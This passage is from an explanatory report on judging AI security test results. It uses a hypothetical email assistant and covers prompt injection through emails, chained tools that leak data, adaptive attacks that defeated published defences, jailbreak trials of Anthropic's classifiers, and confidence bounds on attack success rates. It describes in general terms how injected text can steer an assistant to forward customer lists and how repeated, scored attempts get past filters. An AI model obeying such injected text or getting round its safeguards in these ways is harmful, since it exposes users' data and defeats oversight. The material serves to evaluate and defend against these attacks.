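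The assistant can pass once the supplier has added the forgotten credential to the schedule and the reviewer has seen it change. A stolen credential still works until the next replacement. If the supplier replaces credentials every 30 days and the theft happens at a random time, the thief can use the credential for 15 days on average. Daily replacement cuts the average to 12 hours, but a program that sends one email a second can send 43,200 in that time. Rotation may not help at all if the thief has broken into the supplier's credential store, because the thief can collect each new credential as it appears.

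Rotating credentials does even less to prevent prompt injection. A stranger whose email persuades the assistant to forward a customer list doesn't need to steal a credential, because the assistant sends the list using its own valid one, which may be only a minute old. A careful finding might therefore read: "The three credentials that version 4.2 presents to other systems rotate every 30 days, and the old ones stop working. We did not assess the use of stolen credentials or resistance to prompt injection."

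### Checking the wrong thing

A reviewer can carry out every step correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion if what they examined doesn't represent the product. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified object of study as enough to assess the whole. They write about frontier AI developers, but the supplier of an email assistant can lead a reviewer into the same mistake, intentionally or not.

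The supplier may offer for inspection the system most likely to pass. For example, it might sell a premium edition built on a recent model and a cheaper, more popular edition built on an older one. If the reviewer tests only the premium edition, the result may be accurate but not apply to the edition most customers use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria rather than just confirm an approach the company has picked. Similarly, a reviewer should get a list of all installations and choose which ones to test.

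Configuration drift occurs when the live settings gradually diverge from the ones the reviewer checked. For example, a support engineer might temporarily exempt PDF attachments from the filter because a customer complains that it is delaying invoices, then leave the exemption in place for six months. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for changes of this kind. A script that compares the settings with an approved copy every night would detect the exemption, but it would not detect a change in the model's behaviour if the company hosting the model kept the same model name. To check for that, the supplier can rerun a few test requests every night and compare the results with those from the original review.

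Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a supplier might offer one tool that summarises emails but cannot send anything, and a calendar tool that sends invitations but never reads email. Each passes its own review. The supplier then connects them so that the assistant can turn an email discussion into a meeting. A stranger can now send an email telling the assistant to put the latest sales figures in a meeting description and invite an outside address. The calendar tool sends out the figures, although neither tool has broken its own rules. Testing the tools separately cannot reveal this, so the reviewer has to test the whole sequence.

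The reviewer may also draw the boundary too narrowly. Suppose the supplier's engineers investigate faults using an internal copy of the assistant that reads real customers' emails. This copy has no filter, because the filter makes faults harder to reproduce. A review of "the product" could easily exclude it because no customer uses it, but an injected instruction in a customer's email would work there too. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that harm can arise from a model that its developer never releases publicly. One way to find the boundary is to start with a stranger's email, follow it to every system that passes it to a model, and list what each of those systems can do.

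### False and copied evidence

Everything so far assumes that the evidence is genuine. Delve sells compliance software that helps customers collect evidence for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of producing fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks, and telling clients they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer also claimed that different clients had received identical audit reports.

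Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it issues no compliance reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributes the similar wording to standard frameworks and to templates that the auditors provide. Delve says the pre-filled board minutes that DeepDelver objected to are starting points that customers must review and finalise.

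In April the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, claimed that a malicious actor had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes him as saying that the posts relied partly on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. He also said that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. He apologised to customers for the inconvenience and announced free re-audits and a new network of auditors.

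The news reports confirm that the accusations exist, that Delve rejects them, and that the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with the company. Inc. adds that several clients announced they were moving to rival platforms. None of this establishes that Delve fabricated anything, since an investor or a client may leave to avoid embarrassment. Delve also faces a proposed class action, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes the suit as accusing Delve and others of failing to protect personal information, not of fabrication. No finding by a court or regulator on the fabrication claims had turned up by October 2026.

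The dispute is still useful to a reviewer because the two sides disagree about what copied text proves. Delve has a point about templates. If a hundred companies adopt the same control, such as "the company reviews access rights every quarter", that sentence can honestly appear in all their reports. But an identical account of a board meeting, including the directors' questions, can't be true of them all, because they didn't hold the same meeting. A reviewer who finds the same text in two suppliers' reports should therefore check whether it describes a rule both could have adopted or an event that could have happened at only one of them.

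Delve says its customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls. This may be fine, since part of a SOC 2 report is the company's description of its own system, which can be written early. It would be wrong for the draft to contain the results of tests that nobody had yet done, which is close to what DeepDelver alleges. A buyer who doubts a report can ask the audit firm which records it sampled, on what dates, and who wrote the conclusions.

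A company may not know that the SOC 2 report it bought is defective. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them. The maker of the email assistant should therefore read its own report as critically as a customer would, and check that it has the controls the report describes. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that, as accounting firms take on more SOC 2 work, the American Institute of CPAs has given guidance on it to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' audits. This guidance may improve standards over time, but a buyer can't use it to tell whether a particular report is sound.

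A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by producing some of the evidence. During a video call, the reviewer makes up a code word, emails it to the assistant inside a test instruction, and watches the supplier find it in the filter's log. The supplier cannot have prepared that log entry in advance or copied it from another customer's file.

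## Testing the control against attackers who adapt

A log entry with the reviewer's code word shows that the filter stopped one email. Neither that entry nor the supplier's fixed set of 300 emails shows how well the filter works against an attacker who rewrites an email after the filter stops it.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

The supplier ran a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks not designed for the control under test. Researchers who build such sets usually collect attacks that worked against earlier models, so a system that passes has resisted a list of old attacks. The list is easy to rerun after every update, so the supplier can check whether an attack that failed in March works again in June. But developers can train or tune against a public list. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests,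 meaning they score so well that the results barely distinguish a better defence from a worse one. OpenAI responded by training a model to look for new attacks.

Making the list longer helps less than one might expect. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. In the worst case, the attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

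The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the test was small and unusually hard. Still, the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. They attribute this at least partly to tools that find one trick and then reword it. Both tools checked for variety, but they did so by comparing wording. A supplier that advertises 7,000 blocked attacks may therefore have blocked variations on only a few ideas, much as the 300 test emails amount to ten templates.

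The same researchers built their own defence. Off-the-shelf attacks got past it on less than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers that kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The first figure is a share of attempts and the second is a share of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of rewriting. But a buyer who sees only the first figure can't tell how well the defence holds up against an attacker who keeps trying.

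### What makes a test adaptive

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) expect an adaptive attacker to spend considerable resources countering a defence. How well a test imitates such an attacker depends on what the testers know about the control, what they learn from each failed attack, what resources they have and how skilled they are.

Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, even if the owner tries to keep it secret. This is realistic for the email assistant, because an attacker can probably buy a copy and study it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may have the whole model, including its internal workings, may see its outputs and the numerical scores behind them, or may see only the outputs. Someone who emails a company and never hears back has even less access, because they don't see the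 outputs.

Feedback lets an attacker improve. Suppose a filter rates one wording as 93% likely to be an attack and the next as 71%. The attacker knows that the second wording is closer to getting through, even though the filter blocked both. If the filter reported only that it had blocked them, the attacker would have to guess which was closer. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks the scores of the filters they tested. It is fair to assume that attackers can see the scores of a filter that anyone can download, but that assumption is generous to the attacker when the filter runs only on the supplier's servers and its scores are private.

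A budget can be stated as a number of attempts, hours of work, computing time or prize money. Skill is harder to state because people with the same job title can differ greatly. A supplier that asks its own engineers to attack the filter for an afternoon has technically run an adaptive test, but a buyer could infer little from a clean result about whether the filter would withstand a specialist with a month to attack it.

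### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that sort text into safe and unsafe. The last two run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about, and treat an unexpected result as a sign of injection.

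The automated attacks all repeated the same steps, proposing an input, scoring the result, and keeping the best candidates to revise. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring without defeating the defence.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two prompt-based defences, had let through as few as 1% of static attacks, but the adaptive search beat each of them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% for static attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. The rate was lower against PIGuard, a filter, at 71%. MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did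 not know its design and 95% of the time against one who did.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these rates are not necessarily comparable across the 12 defences, so they may not support a ranking. No common test exists, so the researchers followed the procedure from each defence's original evaluation and added some tests of their own. The tasks and the definition of success differed between defences. For one defence, they measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of its own.

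They give more detail for the defences they tested on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents. The table shows two of the four models they used. In the adaptive columns, an attack counts as successful if the search found a working injection for a task within 800 tries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
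|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

No static attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so these results, like the email assistant's clean result, are no evidence that any of these products helped. The adaptive search found a working attack on the undefended model in 75% of tasks.

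The table also qualifies the headline result. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of tasks when there was no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The fall to 47% suggests that Spotlighting may have helped this model, although Nasr and colleagues write that defences of this kind offer no improvement over an undefended model. It is hard to be sure, because they ran the search once per task and report that results vary a lot between runs. They believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, which may be right, but they didn't test it.

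PIGuard had relatively low rates, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. A filter that keeps an assistant from reading an email also blocks any attack in that email, but a customer who bought the assistant to handle email will soon switch the filter off. Help Net Security reports a similar problem with PromptGuard. In one test, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the Waterloo team's defence, but the agent it protected finished only about 16% of its users' tasks while under attack.

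Nasr and colleagues left out most designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because those designs would have blocked the attacks automatically in most of the chosen tasks. Their results therefore apply to defences that try to make a model recognise or ignore bad instructions, and are not evidence against systems that restrict what the model can do.

### The human contest

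The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was present, so they adapted to what they saw rather than to a published design. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

Contest participants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people had independent tries and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A supplier that hires one good tester should therefore not expect that person to succeed in as many scenarios as a contest's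 participants do together.

The contest also ran each task with the defence on and off, a comparison that the supplier of the email assistant left out. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% without PromptGuard to 23.8% with it. It is more likely that different people attempted the two challenges, or that they had improved by the time they reached the second, than that PromptGuard made the model easier to fool. Nasr and colleagues point out that most submissions in an open contest may come from beginners, or from people sending the same thing repeatedly, so an average over all submissions can make a defence look stronger than it is.

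### Controls that only raise the attacker's cost

A supplier could fairly object that this standard is too strict, because a control that is slow to break can still deter most attackers, just as a door lock that takes an hour to pick will send most burglars elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied only whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. They accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

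Their results still contain a rough measure of the effort an attack takes, the median number of tries before the search first succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 with no defence to 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised it from 58 to 110. These medians leave out the tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. Even so, a program can make 110 tries without much expense.

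The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how much expert time it takes to jailbreak advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

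These results suggest that better safeguards make some attacks much slower, but they contradict any claim that the safeguards stop a determined expert. The time needed also depends on the request and the company. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team (the staff who attack a system to test it) says that one provider's latest model might take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's about five hours. Requests that companies have worked less hard to block might take ten minutes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A supplier who quotes "five hours of expert effort" should say what the experts were trying to obtain. These figures are all for jailbreaks, so they don't show how long it takes to write an email that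 hijacks an assistant.

An attack's cost may or may not deter attackers, depending on what they can gain and how often they can reuse the attack. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs five hours to find an email that makes the assistant send out a customer list. If the email works at only one company and the list is worth $200, the attacker spends $500 and loses money. If the same email works at all of the supplier's 1,000 customers, the cost falls to 50 cents per company. Automation can lower the cost further. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an estimate based on expert hours may already overstate an attack's cost.

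A slower attack also gives the defender time to notice it. If an attacker needs 250 emails, the company could notice the attack at any of them. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attempts, and suggests logging failed tool calls so that staff can spot an attack early. But if the attacker buys a copy of the assistant to practise on, the first email the victim receives may work. A supplier that relies on the effort an attack takes should therefore be able to show that someone watches for repeated failures, including in trial accounts.

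### A clean trial followed by a wider one

Anthropic's trials of Constitutional Classifiers show that a clean test result can be accurate at the time and not hold later. These classifiers filter a model's input and output. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company first invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about dangerous science and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

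Anthropic then revised the system and tested the new version with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. This is good evidence that the classifiers make those prompts less likely to succeed, some of which Anthropic had designed to get around classifiers.

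From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

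A five-day trial would have given Anthropic a second clean result to publish. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on 5 February, partway through the trial. The prizes may have attracted more effort, but it isn't possible to tell from the published results.

The version, the questions and most likely many of the people were different in the public trial, so it doesn't show that the earlier report was false. The abstract of the research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, limits the earlier result to "an early classifier-guarded LLM". A reader who remembered only that 3,000 hours of attacks had failed would have expected too much of the next version.

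Anthropic argues that two features made the public trial easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have watched for suspicious users and updated the filters. Both points are reasonable, and both features suit a test. Changing the system partway through, for example, would have made the result hard to interpret.

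The scoring is more debatable. When the first trial's results appeared, Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since one that worked on some of the questions would also be worrying. Under Anthropic's rule, a participant who obtained nine of the ten answers failed. The rule is appropriate for testing against an attacker who needs help with every step of a long process, but not against one who needs a single answer. Anthropic's chart of the public trial shows 339 users passing the first question, which is also Anthropic's count of participants. Either everyone passed it, or Anthropic counted only those who did.

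The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results. That rate is low, but with only four successful users, one wrong grade could matter. Anthropic checked the records and regraded the two users who had fallen one question short.

Anthropic said it would use the findings in later versions. Each new version needs its own test, because neither the clean result nor the successful jailbreaks will necessarily apply to a changed filter.

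### How success grows with the number of attempts

Developers publish many of their attack results in system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a benchmark for tool use separately from tests against adaptive attackers. Some published results also show how an attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. VentureBeat summarises the card for Opus 4.6, including tests in which the model operated a graphical interface. Schneier (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

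| Model and test | Success with 1 attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given in the summary | 57.1% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% within 200 |
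| Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

For Opus 5, allowing the attacker 15 attempts instead of one raises the chance of success tenfold. If a supplier quotes 0.2%, that figure is accurate only for an attacker who stops after one email.

The results for Opus 4.6 also depend heavily on the setting. The model resisted every attempt in one environment and gave way in most cases in another. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate on the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%, but a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The benchmark in the table gives 0.5% for one attempt on that model. None of these figures is a general success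 rate for Opus 4.8, and none was measured on an email assistant.

Opus 5 did better than its competitors on the benchmark Anthropic reported. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Professional red-teamers had attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments. If the scenarios were the same, a buyer should ask whether the attackers wrote new attacks for Opus 5 or reused those that had worked on earlier models. Even if the attacks were new, the true failure rate could be above zero, and a reader can calculate an upper confidence bound on it from the 129 scenarios.

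Some published figures are harder to use because it is unclear what they count. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on the trade site Auton AI News, reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure means that 2.87% of single attempts succeeded, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a good chance of succeeding at least once. The model is much stronger if 2.87% is instead the share of tasks on which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

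Independent test results are becoming easier to find. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's measurements of how often prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3%. The 2.3% for Argon may not be comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, because Gray Swan's change log refers to version 2.0 of its benchmark and the two models may have faced different versions.

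Public contests add large numbers of human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes, drew on a large competition in indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in October Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for new attacks on leading models.

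An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. In a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 per participant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. But 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Gray Swan's contests collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so neither the per-attempt nor the per-attacker rate is for prompt injection alone.

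### What a test report must state

Readers can interpret a result only if the report describes the test that produced it. At a minimum it should state:

1. Versions. This means the model, system prompt, filter, tools and settings, and the version of any benchmark.
2. The attacker's knowledge and access. The report should say whether testers had the filter's design, its code or its scores, and what they saw after each attempt.
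3. The budget. Relevant figures are the number of testers, their experience, their hours, any prize money and any computing power they used.
4. Attempts. The report should give the number allowed for each task and the success rate after one attempt and after many, and say whether each rate counts attempts, tasks or attackers. It should also estimate how many different techniques the testers used, since thousands of rewordings may be one attack.
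5. Scoring. Readers need to know what counted as a success, what happened to partial successes, who or what judged them and how often the judge was wrong. The report should also say how much ordinary work the system completed with the control on and off.
6. The stopping rule. The supplier should decide before the test when it will end, and report every run. If it can stop whenever the results look good, or fix the filter and start again without saying so, it can obtain a clean result from a weak control.

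A report on the email assistant could fit all of this into a paragraph:

"Four specialists spent 160 hours attacking version 4.2 of the assistant, which used filter 3.1. They had the filter's documentation and could see whether it blocked each email, but not its scores. They could send up to 200 emails for each of 50 tasks. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent any message the user had not requested, and a person checked every case. With the filter off, the testers succeeded in 12 tasks on the first email and in 31 within 200 emails. With it on, they succeeded in 1 task on the first email and in 9 within 200. They used about 14 techniques. The assistant completed 96 of 100 ordinary requests with the filter off and 94 with it on. We fixed the 160 hours in advance, ran the test once and changed nothing during it."

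These invented figures would support a claim that the filter reduces successful attacks by skilled outsiders with 200 tries. They would also show the buyer that such outsiders still succeeded in 9 of 50 tasks. The supplier would also need to say whether the testers started with the filter on or off. Testers who start with it off can use what they learn in the second half, so it is better for two of the four testers to start with it on.

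## Calculating what a test result rules out

If testers report how many attacks they tried, a reader can calculate how high the true success rate could still be. The calculation is easiest when every attack failed, as with the email assistant's 300 test emails. The first calculation assumes that each email is an independent random draw from the emails an attacker would send, that each has the same chance of succeeding, and that the tester notices every success. The supplier's test probably breaks all of these assumptions, so the first answer will be too favourable.

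### The bound after a clean test

If the success rate is p, the probability that all n emails fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.95^300, or about 1 in 5 million, so the clean result is very strong evidence against a 5% rate. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 74%, so the same result is hardly any evidence against a 0.1% rate.

By convention, statisticians reject the rates at which a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

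p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 clean tests, the bound is 0.99%. It can be approximated as 3/n, which gives 1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, the bound is 2.3%. If one of the supplier's 300 emails had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6% by the exact method Kaur recommends.

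The 95% describes the method, not the probability that the rate is below 0.99%. Testers who always calculate their bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time, provided they report every run. If the true rate is 1%, a run of 300 emails comes out clean about 5% of the time, but a supplier that does ten runs and reports only the best has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean run.

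### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Even at a rate below 1%, an attacker who sends many emails can be likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 0.99%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli apply the same formula to control software that processes many inputs a second.

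| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1% |

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many tests. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean tests. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 customers each received 100 malicious emails, at least one email would almost certainly succeed.

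Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate on one attempt was 4.7%. The formula would predict 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has already failed 50 times is probably working on a hard one. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

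### Tests that resemble each other

The supplier's 300 emails came from ten templates, 30 from each, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent tests would. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a template are. It is 0 when one email's result gives no information about the others from its template, and 1 when all 30 succeed or fail together.

The usual correction, which Kaur applies to benchmarks, is to divide the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each cluster. If ρ is 0.5 and m is 30, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 300 emails then provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.99% to about 14%.

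Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for the bound gives only a rough guide. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between templates. The bounds from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, but both are well above 0.99%.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of tests | Bound from the effective number | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
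|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

The supplier can't tell from its own test which row applies. To estimate the correlation, it would need to see how successes cluster by template, and it had no successes. It therefore has to assume a value and state it. Running the same emails with the filter off might produce enough successes for an estimate, but the correlation could be different with the filter on.

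With ρ = 0.5, doubling the test to 60 emails per template raises the effective number only from 19.4 to 19.7. Keeping the total at 300 emails but sending 15 from each of 20 templates raises it to 37.5.

Running one prompt several times creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a user can't calculate how often a single response is harmful.

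Results depend on each other most when an attacker adapts. Kaur counts 100 emails from one expert, each revised in light of the last, as a single trial because they all come from one line of attack. A second trial needs a different person who starts afresh, with no shared notes. If five such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the share that would succeed is 45%. By the same calculation, the failure of 183 people in Anthropic's first test of its Constitutional Classifiers is compatible with up to 1.6% of similar people succeeding. In a later public test of a different version, 4 of 339 people (1.2%) succeeded.

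### Successes that the scorer misses

A test can also find no successful attacks because the scorer missed them. If the supplier's scorer, whether a person or a program, notices only 80% of successful attacks, the original bound of 0.99% applies only to those it notices. The bound on all successful attacks is 0.99% ÷ 0.8, or 1.24%. The supplier can measure the scorer's detection rate by planting known successes among the results and counting how many the scorer finds.

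This correction is small because it assumes that the scorer misses successes at random. However many emails the supplier sends, the test gives no bound on successes that the scorer does not check for, such as a misreported email.

### Attacks outside the sample

Suppose the filter catches every injected instruction in English and none in Polish. The supplier could test it with a million different English emails, observe no successful attacks and calculate an upper bound of 0.0003% on the attack success rate. That bound would be correct for English emails, but an attacker writing in Polish would still get past the filter.

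Increasing the sample size does not remove this limit. According to Kaur, a clean result on prompts from one source places no upper bound on the rate for prompts from another, unless the tester can show how the two sources are related. An attacker has good reason to choose a source that the tester left out.

Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of similarity, the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is good evidence that the sets don't represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to. It would be more useful to know whether they represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

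### Two results from 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of sample size long before LLMs existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

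Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for something similar, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy of the system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average. One failure is the minimum a tester could wait for, and an estimate based on it would be very imprecise.

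Testing can still take far too long if engineers fix each fault as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the trend. Frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% per input over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where making the average time to failure nearly four times longer took almost twelve times as much total testing.

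They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage it might do, so a tester can be confident in the repaired version only after it has run for a long time without failing. If the supplier changes its filter after email 250 and the next 50 emails fail, only those 50 count as tests of the new version, and the bound is 5.8%.

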